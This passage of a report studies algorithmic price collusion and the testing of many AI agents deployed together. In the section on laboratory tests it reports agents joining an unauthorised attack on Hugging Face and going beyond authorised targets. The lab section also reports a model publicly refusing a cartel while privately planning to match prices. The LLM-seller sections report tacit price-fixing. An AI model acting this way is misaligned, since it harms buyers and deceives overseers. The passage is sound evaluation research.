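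A price ceiling stops the growth, even if only one seller in the ring sets it. If profnath had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at about $254. But prices would still have climbed to the cap and stayed there, so a high ceiling allows a large overcharge.

A rule based only on the seller's own costs breaks the loop, because the price no longer depends on the rival's. Mixing the two kinds of rule can leave a less visible problem. Suppose profnath had given equal weight to a cost-based price of 50 dollars and to its undercutting rule. Its price $p_t$ would then follow

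$$p_{t+1} = 0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times 1.268\, p_t,$$

which settles at about 68 dollars. That is 37% above the cost-based price, yet nobody would find it remarkable. Prices would grow without limit only if the rival's price had more than about 79% of the weight.

The fly book's price probably did little harm to buyers, who could choose a cheap used copy. It did hurt the sellers, because a copy priced in the millions will not sell. Their pricing rules were proxies for profit that stopped tracking it once the rules interacted, which is a specification gap. A program that learns from its actual profits can avoid that gap and still charge buyers too much.

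### Calvano and colleagues' experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two firms that sell similar products and choose prices at the same time, over and over. Each product costs 1 to make. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

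$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. A lower price attracts customers from the rival and from this group, but some customers stay with the more expensive firm because they prefer its product.

The formula gives two benchmarks. In the competitive outcome, each firm sets the price that maximises its own profit given the other's price, and each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 per period. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge about 1.93 for each product and earn 0.337 on each. The share of customers who buy anything would fall from 94% to 73%, so the higher price would prevent sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller, as well as moving money from buyers to sellers.

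The monopoly price is hard to maintain when the firms have different owners. If both firms charge 1.93, either can cut its price to about 1.66 and raise its profit from 0.337 to 0.412 for one period, while the other's profit falls to about 0.20. If the firms set prices only once, both would therefore charge the competitive price.

Each firm's prices came from a *Q-learning* program, which keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each action in each situation. Here an action was one of 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. After charging price $p$ in situation $s$, earning profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the program updates one entry:

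$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ (0.15 in the main experiment) sets the weight given to new experience, and the discount factor $\delta$ (0.95) sets the weight given to future profit. At first the programs chose prices almost at random, to try all the options. Over time they chose randomly less often and instead picked the price with the highest entry. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices.

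Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. They measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ is the monopoly profit. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means full monopoly profit. Across the learning settings they tried, $\Delta$ ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main setting it was 85%, which means each firm earned about 44% more than under competition.

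Calvano and colleagues then tested what kept prices high. Once the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it, typically by 3–4%. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

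Other tests support this reading. When the programs gave future profit much less weight ($\delta = 0.35$), the profit gain $\Delta$ fell to 16%, as theory predicts, because later punishment matters little to a short-sighted seller. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, also priced almost competitively. Adding firms reduced the gain but didn't eliminate it. $\Delta$ was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

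### Do the programs punish price cuts?

Economists usually reserve *collusion* for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent work warns against confusing collusion with prices above the competitive level in general. Buyers pay the same either way, but a remedy that prevents firms from punishing price cuts may do nothing if prices are high because the programs are bad at competing.

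The most practical objection is that the programs learn too slowly. A typical session took around 850,000 periods, or 97 years at one price an hour. Frick (2026) replies in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that newer algorithms need far less time. Q-learning treats prices of 1.78 and 1.81 as unrelated options, whereas Frick's programs used neural networks that apply what they learn about one price to nearby ones. They could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years. In 36% of tests, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In most of the other tests, the cut was profitable, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. Six years is still slow for a real market, and Frick's simulated market had no random changes in demand and no new competitors.

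Faster learning may also prevent collusion if only one seller has it. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a test that paired ordinary Q-learning with a faster neural-network version. The faster program exploited the slower one instead of cooperating with it.

Another objection is that Q-learning updates only one table entry each period, so after charging 1.78, the program learns nothing about what it would have earned at 1.66. A *synchronous* program also estimates the profit from every price it did not choose, so it quickly learns when undercutting would have been more profitable. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that synchronous learning brought prices down to the competitive level among programs that maximised only immediate profit. This suggests that some high prices occur because the programs fail to learn which prices would earn more.

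*Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, attributes the difference to how the programs explored. Programs that tried prices mechanically could get stuck at high ones by mistake, but those that explored at random learned genuine collusion. The group's 2020 finding that short-sighted programs priced almost competitively supports this. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that collusion disappears when Q-learning programs explore enough, and adds that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

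Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, make the most direct challenge to the punishment account. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the response to a forced cut, which was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. Then they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The rival usually cut its price just as it had after an undercut, which makes little sense as a way to discourage undercutting. (Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier.)

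In 89% of pairs, all 225 possible situations led back to the same long-run prices, so prices in these pairs would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure of 92% and read it as a sign that the programs reliably resume cooperation. The recovery is not in dispute, and it fits both accounts.

Two further tests are harder to reconcile with punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the most profitable way to exploit each program's learned strategy, which could involve many price changes, would have raised the other program's long-run profit by an average of 17.5%. When they trained five pairs of programs under rules closer to the original experiment, the gain was still 10.4%. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had found that their programs fell only 0.2% short of the best response on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure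 covers only single-step improvements, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response, so the discrepancy remains partly unexplained.

They also paired programs that had learned in separate sessions and switched off further learning. Prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. This weakens one reply to the slowness objection, that firms could train their programs in a simulator before using them. In the real market, a program trained that way would face competitors it had not trained with, and its high prices would probably collapse until it had learned again.

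Some theoretical results are also reassuring. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) models sellers who estimate demand from noisy sales data. Sellers who included rivals' prices in their estimates earned more than those who ignored them, and when every seller included them, prices converged to the competitive level. However, these sellers set prices to maximise their expected earnings in the next period, so they could not use the long-term strategies that Calvano and colleagues describe.

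The high prices in simulations are well established, but their cause is not. A pricing program can keep prices high without any threat of retaliation if it never tries the price cuts that would be profitable.

### Language-model sellers

Language models avoid the slowness problem because they need no training in the market where they set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the first such experiment, published by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in 2024. They gave GPT-4 control of each firm in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market for 300 periods. Each model received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers did not give the models the demand formula or any way to contact each other.

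The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both asked for the highest long-run profit. The first included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts but were much higher with the first, and many of its runs came close to monopoly profits.

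They also rewound some runs and replaced a model's notes with text about avoiding a price war. Prices were then significantly higher than in the original runs. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because the reasons a model states may not be what produced its price.

Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a difference between prompts in the same direction, but lower prices. Under the profitability prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% under the undercutting prompt. The size of the effect therefore depends on the model as well as the wording.

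Most early studies gave every seller the same model, but real competitors may use different ones. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four firms in a similar market and varied which models ran them. Lee used the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each allowed, and tested 11 combinations in 20 runs each of 200 periods. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows results from the last 50 periods, using the same profit measure as Calvano and colleagues.

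| Sellers | Profit gain (0 = competition, 1 = monopoly) | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT result shows why an evaluator should not measure harm to buyers by profit. Profits were below the competitive level because prices had drifted so high that many customers bought nothing. Four of the Gemini runs had a similar problem, as all the firms opened at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and stayed there. On average, buyers in the all-GPT and all-Gemini markets did worse than they would have under a cartel.

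Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both mostly stopped changing their prices after about 30 periods, so markets with Gemini and another fairly stable model tended to settle at high prices. The market with one of each model was close to competitive on average, but 3 of its 20 runs ended near monopoly profits. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only that market's fall in profits remained statistically significant, and only on one of the two main tests.

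The sellers that kept prices high gained less than their slightly cheaper rivals. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini firm, the Gemini firm lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. High prices thus persisted with little punishment of undercutting, as in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's account of Q-learning.

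Lee's exact ranking will probably not last, since providers often replace their models and stronger ones may behave differently. But the experiments show that sellers can reach high prices without a shared algorithm or years of training.

### German petrol stations

The strongest evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where AI pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. For *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues had detailed price records for every station in the country but no list of which stations had bought the software, so they inferred which ones had it from the prices.

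A station counted as an adopter of the software if it showed sudden, lasting shifts in at least two of three behaviours within eight weeks of each other: how many times a day it changed its price, how large those price changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017, just after the software became widely available. That timing makes the method credible, although it will have misclassified some stations.

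Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins, or a station might adopt because local competition was about to change. The researchers therefore used an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but has no other connection to its margins. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that headquarters had decided to support the software, perhaps with training or subsidies, and that decision should not depend on conditions at one station. The method would fail if brands introduced the software together with other changes that raised margins, such as a new national pricing policy.

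In the July 2020 draft, adopters' margins rose by about 12% on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by nearly 30%, or 3.4 cents a litre, when both did. That is €1.70 on a 50-litre tank.

The percentages varied between versions of the paper, so the pattern is more secure than any single figure. A Queen's University working paper listed under Assad gives margin increases of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for two-station markets where both adopted. The abstract of the published version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) omits percentages but reports the same pattern and extends it to three-station markets, with margins rising only if all the stations adopted. Frick, citing a 2023 version, describes the increase as almost a third.

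Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no competitors, or at those whose only rival had not adopted it. They should have risen at both if the software worked by predicting demand better or tracking wholesale costs more closely, so the comparison between markets also helps to exclude this less worrying explanation.

Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs gradually learned to avoid competing, since software that could not compete would have raised margins immediately. The delay fits that explanation but does not show what the programs learned. The researchers also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands.

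The result for a single adopter matters most to someone evaluating such software. A trial at one of two neighbouring stations would have found no rise in margins across the local market, so the evaluator might have approved a product that raised them by more than a quarter once both stations used it.

### Rent-setting software

Sellers can also affect one another through a shared supplier. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants brought a series of lawsuits against the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers, alleging that the software had enabled landlords to collude on rents. The US Justice Department later brought its own case, which focused on landlords feeding private data about their leases into software that then advised their competitors.

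The tenants' main case ended in a settlement. Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* reports that a federal court approved the agreements in October 2026. The defendants who settled also agreed to change their business practices, according to the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

Governments have reached separate agreements with landlords. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* describes one in which a landlord agreed to pay penalties to nine states. RealPage settled with the federal government and argued that this also ended the states' claims. The states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

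The defendants preferred to pay rather than face the cost and risk of a trial, so these settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. The defendants in the tenants' settlement deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

The main rival explanation is that the software prices more accurately. Landlords who used to adjust rents slowly would charge more when demand was strong and less when it was weak, so rents would rise in a boom without coordination. If this were the whole explanation, a landlord's rents should not depend on whether its neighbours use the same software, and the software should cut rents promptly to fill empty flats when demand falls. Coordination would keep rents higher and leave more flats empty than competition would, especially where most landlords use the software. The German study tested whether prices depended on competitors'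 use of pricing software, and the same test would be better evidence about rents than the size of a settlement.

### Remedies

Telling a pricing program not to collude appears to help only a little. Garra tested three measures on DeepSeek sellers in the two-firm market, with seven runs for each prompt. The table's index is based on price, with 0 as the competitive level and 1 as the monopoly level.

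| Measure | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that a regulator is monitoring the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages for overcharging | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Even with the warning, six of the seven runs under the profitability prompt ended above the competitive price. Lee describes a separate experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which several models chose quantities instead of prices. They also found that outside enforcement reduced collusion, while a prohibition in the prompt did not.

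In Garra's damages scheme, the simulated regulator became more likely to detect overcharging as prices rose, and each firm's penalty grew with its accumulated overcharge. The models were not given the formula, and their only feedback was lower profits. Scaling the penalty to the harm matters because a fixed fine is the same for a small overcharge as for a large one, so it gives a cartel no reason to choose a lower price. But Garra's simulation gave the regulator the exact competitive price. A real regulator would have to estimate it, and could mistakenly punish sellers for passing on higher costs.

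The third seller had the largest effect, although it chose prices at random around the old competitive level. Part of that effect is ordinary competition, since any extra seller takes customers from the others. The experiment can't separate that part from the effect of disrupting the two models' pricing pattern.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest breaking up established pairs of pricing programs, for example by making firms retrain or replace them. In their simulations, this would remove most of the overcharge at first. But when Calvano and colleagues let newly paired programs keep learning, the programs partly restored their high profits over tens of thousands of periods, so the pairs would have to be broken up repeatedly. Requiring competitors to buy their programs from different suppliers might stop them from sharing private data, but Lee found the highest profits in a market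 with two suppliers.

Regulators could also forbid pricing programs from using rivals' prices. This would have prevented the fly-book cascade, but it would not reliably keep prices from settling above the competitive level. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, two sellers who ignored each other's prices and experimented too little sometimes ended up near the competitive price and sometimes near the collusive one.

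## Testing many copies together before release

A trial of pricing software at one of two neighbouring German petrol stations would have found no harm, because margins rose only where both stations used it. Most tests of AI models have the same weakness. As *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* points out, a benchmark does not react when the model gets better at it.

The paper describes a test by its distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the collection of situations the model faces. In a static test, $\mathcal{D}$ stays the same whatever the model does. After release, customers, rivals and institutions react to the model's behaviour, or policy, $\pi$, so the model faces a different distribution, $\mathcal{D}_\pi$. Adding more tasks to the test doesn't help if none of them react to the model. In the earlier formula for $\Delta W$, a static test can capture only the first bracket,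 the effect of a change while everyone else behaves as before.

### Competing reservation agents

The same paper describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three rival AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' software responds by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to demand that isn't real. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system did what its owner wanted.

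The story has no numbers, but a small model can show what an evaluator would look for. Suppose 100 parties want to eat out. A party without an agent finds a table 80% of the time, as long as enough are free. An agent always finds one, but it also holds a second table as a backup and releases it too late for anyone else to use. Agents book before people do. The table below shows how many of the 100 parties eat.

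| Parties with an agent | 100 tables | 120 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 20% | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| 30% | 70 | 86 | 86 |
| 40% | 60 | 80 | 88 |
| 50% | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| 100% | 50 | 60 | 100 |

For example, with 100 tables, 100 parties and 30% adoption, the agents hold 60 tables for 30 parties. That leaves 40 tables for the other 70 parties, so only 70 of the 100 parties eat.

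When one copy of the agent is tested alone, its user's chance of getting dinner rises from 80% to 100%, and nobody else loses a table. On the busiest night, however, the agent does harm once more than 20% of parties have one, and at full adoption only half of its users get dinner. With 120 tables, the harm begins at 40% adoption, and with 200 tables, the agent does no harm at any level of adoption.

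### The adoption sweep

An evaluator can look for this change of sign in six steps:

1. Build a shared environment in which one agent's action changes what the next one finds. Here the shared resource is the stock of tables.
2. Choose the system outcome and the harm margin before the first run. The outcome should cover people without the agent too.
3. Raise adoption from 0 to 100% in small steps, and repeat each step with different users, as in the simulations of three Italian cities.
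4. Repeat the sweep at different loads and with different mixes of models.
5. Let the other parties adapt, and run the sweep again.
6. Compare the outcome at each step with the outcome at zero adoption. Record where the effect changes sign and where the harm exceeds the margin.

With 100 tables and a margin of five parties, the agent passes the test at adoption rates up to 25%. A developer who expects half the city to use the agent should not release it in this form.

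The fourth step requires testing across a sensible range of loads. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly decided whether to try for a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others wanted it. More sophisticated agents improved or worsened the collective outcome depending on a single number, the ratio of capacity to population. A developer can often estimate that ratio before release and test values on either side of it.

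The mix of models matters because copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment. If 100 agents want 50 places and each independently tries with a probability of one half, usually between 40 and 60 turn up. If they all reason identically from the same facts, either all 100 turn up or none do. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that agents left shared capacity unused because their choices aligned, even though all the evidence they received was correct. Information common to all the agents kept their choices aligned, and the additions that helped differed between agents. In one of the paper's tasks, private random numbers brought a group's losses close to those of agents choosing independently.

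Adaptation can reduce the harm or increase it. Suppose the restaurants learn to accept one extra booking for every backup booking. The empty tables fill, and all 100 parties can eat even at full adoption. The developers might then tell their agents to hold three tables. A test with restaurants that don't adapt would overstate the harm, and a test that stopped after the restaurants' first response could understate it.

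The runs should also be long. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight language models on 828 economic cases and found safety violations in 8.5% to 40.6% of them, depending on the model. In simulations lasting 30 periods, some agents that complied at first began to break the rules as the pressure to perform increased, which a one-period test would have missed.

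### Were the agents well behaved on their own?

A population test can show that interaction caused a harm only if the same agents behave well when they don't interact. Recent experiments vary considerably in how well they establish that the agents do.

Shen and colleagues provide the most direct baseline because they gave each of their 12 tasks to both a single agent and a team built from the same model. Ten tasks required a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, in a situation where US regulators had acted against a real company. The other two required software. One was a news recommender that could get more views by promoting false articles, and the other was a hospital policy that could save money by missing sepsis cases.

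The main results are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. People who did not know the source of each proposal rated 74 proposals on how ethical the result would be if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.72 and teams 0.38. There was also a gap in the automated scores, partly because single agents refused the job more often and refusals received a perfect score. About 78% of that gap remained when the researchers left out refusals.

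The transcripts suggest that this happened partly because managers split the work into narrow jobs, and agents with narrow jobs tended to ignore ethical limits that their instructions didn't mention. Some agents objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though that agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

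The single agents behaved better on the same tasks and by the same measure, though not perfectly. The finding does not hold for every model. With the later Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the business proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news recommender. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, partly because its single agents also scored poorly. A developer therefore has to repeat the comparison for each new model and each kind of task.

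These teams also worked for one principal with one goal, and the number of teams never varied, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a market when many firms use such teams.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated larger groups, each made up of 50 copies of one model. Each copy supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked one copy at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The copies had no memory and gave no reasons. The researchers repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

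Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. The probability that an agent chose A closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows the majority and $h$ measures its own leaning towards A. The same equation describes simple magnets, and it implies that a group can stay stuck on the opinion its members lean against if $\beta > 1$ and

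$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 2$, the limit is about 0.27. A model with $h = 0.2$ chooses A 69% of the time in an evenly split group. If 95% of the others support B, it chooses A only 6% of the time, and the group settles with about 94% supporting B. With $h = 0.3$, the group would eventually return to A.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for a small GPT-5 model. The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion. On one question about gender, 35 of these agents switched a group of 50 to a new opinion, which the group kept after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 of them had no lasting effect.

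De Marzo and colleagues describe the agents as "each perfectly aligned when tested alone", but they inferred each model's leaning from its choices inside groups and report no separate safety test. Many of the opinion pairs, such as pizza against pasta and several ordinary political disputes, also have no safe answer. The experiment is good evidence that a majority can reverse a model's choice, but it doesn't show whether a majority can make a model that reliably refuses harmful requests start accepting them.

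In the third experiment, *Draining the Energy Commons* put four copies of one model in charge of four homes, one each, that shared an energy store. After using its own daytime surplus, each home still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, or 11 kWh for all four. The store refilled fastest when it was half full. The researchers changed only the refill rate, so that demand was 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of the fastest possible refill. They told each copy to keep its own home supplied for as long as the run lasted and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The copies couldn't communicate.

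The tests covered small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model and load. At loads of 80% and 100%, the store stayed at least half full in almost every run. At 110%, its average shortfall below that level was 13–36%, depending on the model, and at 120% it was 39–58%. In 29 of the 30 runs at the highest load, the store ran virtually empty, and nearly all the resulting purchases from the grid came in the second half of the run. An evaluator who tested only the 80% and 100% loads, or stopped after four rounds, would have seen almost no shortfall.

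The agents could have avoided this. At the highest load, the store could supply 9.17 kWh a round indefinitely, so each home needed to give up only about 0.46 kWh of the 10 kWh it used each night, or buy that much from the grid. A plan the researchers calculated under the same rules kept the store at least half full.

Here the evidence that the agents behave well individually comes from the run with plentiful energy. That run shows that they don't always drain the store, but no agent was given a store to manage alone when energy was scarce. The researchers also calculated that four self-interested homes would preserve the store too if they gave enough weight to later rounds, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The agents may have planned badly, misunderstood how the store refills, or failed to coordinate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations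 apart. A useful extra test would give one agent one home and a store a quarter of the size. If that agent also drained its store, this would show that the failure can happen without multiple agents.

### Test environments that respond

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* calls for "dynamic evaluation", in which the model faces *adaptive counterparties*, meaning people or programs that change their strategy in response to it. For the reservation agent, these would be restaurants that can overbook or demand a deposit, diners who can walk in without booking, and rival agents that can copy its tricks.

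The paper sets several requirements. The counterparties must adapt strategically rather than at random, and the evaluator has to choose a learning method for them and calibrate them against real deployments. The evaluator must also decide how many levels of prediction to model, because restaurants may predict the agent while the agent predicts the restaurants' predictions. The final score describes the state that the whole system is approaching, so the evaluator should name the kind of equilibrium the test is meant to measure. Scores must also be comparable across runs, models and sets of counterparties.

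According to the paper, no existing method meets all these requirements. Some tests of dangerous capabilities include other parties, but those parties usually follow a script, so the system may settle into a different equilibrium from the one it would reach after release.

The proposal is persuasive about what static tests miss. But the paper also argues that nobody can predict how people and institutions will respond to a capable new system, because the situation has never occurred. This counts against the proposal, since the designer of an adaptive test has to make such predictions when choosing how the counterparties learn. Adaptive tests are therefore better at revealing plausible failures that a static test would miss than at showing that no failure will occur.

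### What the leading laboratories test

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on swarms of Claude agents that produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. The agents cooperated efficiently when they could treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but had more trouble dealing with one another as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

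Laboratories also publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated business. The website NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. Twelve runs each are too few to rank the models, because a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if both were equally prone to form cartels. In one case, Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' higher prices. An evaluator who read only the messages between sellers would have missed this, which is a good reason to measure what buyers pay.

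Much of the other published testing concerns how one model treats a user or an attacker. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its agentic safety tests cover malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, automated influence campaigns, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card, discusses influence campaigns and prompt injection under the same heading. These tests don't measure what happens to a shared resource when many customers run well-behaved copies.

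In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a security evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after communicating on an unauthorised message board, according to the independent evaluator METR. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the test, as OpenAI describes it, concerns the conduct of a single model, so it can't show whether many copies would influence one another.

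OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on dots, its always-on personal agents, to the GPT-6 Astra card. If people in a city used such agents to book restaurants, the outcome would depend on how many people used them and on the number of tables. A developer can't test every such setting, so a firm planning a wide deployment should ask which tests the developer has run with many copies together, then run its own across a range of realistic loads.

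### How these tests can mislead

Unrealistic counterparties can produce errors in either direction. The reservation agent will look too harmful if restaurants never demand deposits, and too safe if rivals never copy its backup bookings. Running the sweep with several kinds of counterparty will show whether the verdict depends on them. If it does, the evaluator should report the range of results.

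Results can also depend on the prompt. In simulated pricing markets, changing the wording turned mostly competitive prices into mostly high ones. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt. Agents followed the majority with all five, but for some pairs of opinions the wording determined whether a group could get stuck. *Draining the Energy Commons* used only one prompt, so it isn't clear how much a firmer warning about the store would have helped. Greater reasoning effort cut the average shortfall from 46% to 10% for the Gemini model, but made no significant difference for the other two.

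A third problem is having too few agents. With four agents, adoption can rise only in steps of 25 percentage points, so a test of the reservation agent would skip past the change of sign at 20%. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that two or three agents negotiating prices are too few for cascading shifts of opinion or complex market behaviour to appear. A protocol for taking turns may work with a handful of agents but fail when many agents flood the channel. A small group may also understate the risk, since De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of 20 to 500 and found that models' own leanings tended to weaken as groups grew, while their tendency to follow the majority held steady or strengthened.

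Adding more agents to a test doesn't remove the need to run it many times. In the energy experiment, the four homes affect one another, as do successive rounds, so the researchers counted each run as one observation. Someone who treated 4 agents over 24 rounds as 96 independent observations would be far too confident in the result.

How people change is the hardest thing to simulate. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* gives the example of radiologists who work with an AI system. Junior doctors learn to read scans the way the system does, while senior doctors lose practice and catch fewer of its mistakes. The system then learns from the outputs they confirm. This could take years, and a simulated doctor with fixed skills would not show it.

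### Calibration with field data

Records from before release can replace many of the guesses in a simulator. For the reservation agent, booking data can show how often people fail to find a table, how late they cancel, and how restaurants responded to past waves of no-shows. Customers' real instructions can replace prompts the evaluator made up. To check the simulator, the evaluator can fit it to some weeks of data and see how well it predicts the other weeks.

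A single measurement can greatly change the result. In the example, people without an agent find a table 80% of the time, so the effect on the busiest night changes sign at 20% adoption. If booking records show that the true figure is 90%, the sign changes at 10%, because the agent has fewer wasted tables to fill.

Calibration is much worse at correcting errors about conditions that nobody has yet observed. At 10% adoption, 82 parties eat whether the city has 100, 120 or 200 tables. A simulator with the wrong number of tables would exactly match field data from an early release but still give the wrong forecast for full adoption. The evaluator can reduce this risk by comparing intermediate quantities, such as the number of unbooked tables, as well as the final outcome. At 10% adoption, a city with 100, 120 or 200 tables has 8, 28 or 108 unbooked, and with 100 tables, a few more agents will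 start taking tables that other people would have used.

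## Live experiments when users affect one another

Simulations rely on guesses about how people will react, while live experiments show how they do. The usual kind is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version of a product. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, so a large enough difference between them must come from the new version. The test can still wrongly predict what will happen when everyone has the new version.

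Suppose a share $p$ of a city's drivers uses a navigation app. A trip takes $30 + 3p$ minutes without the app and $28 + 3p$ minutes with it. Using the app saves a driver 2 minutes but slows everyone down, for instance by crowding junctions that used to flow freely.

| Adoption rate | User's trip (min) | Non-user's trip (min) | Average trip (min) |
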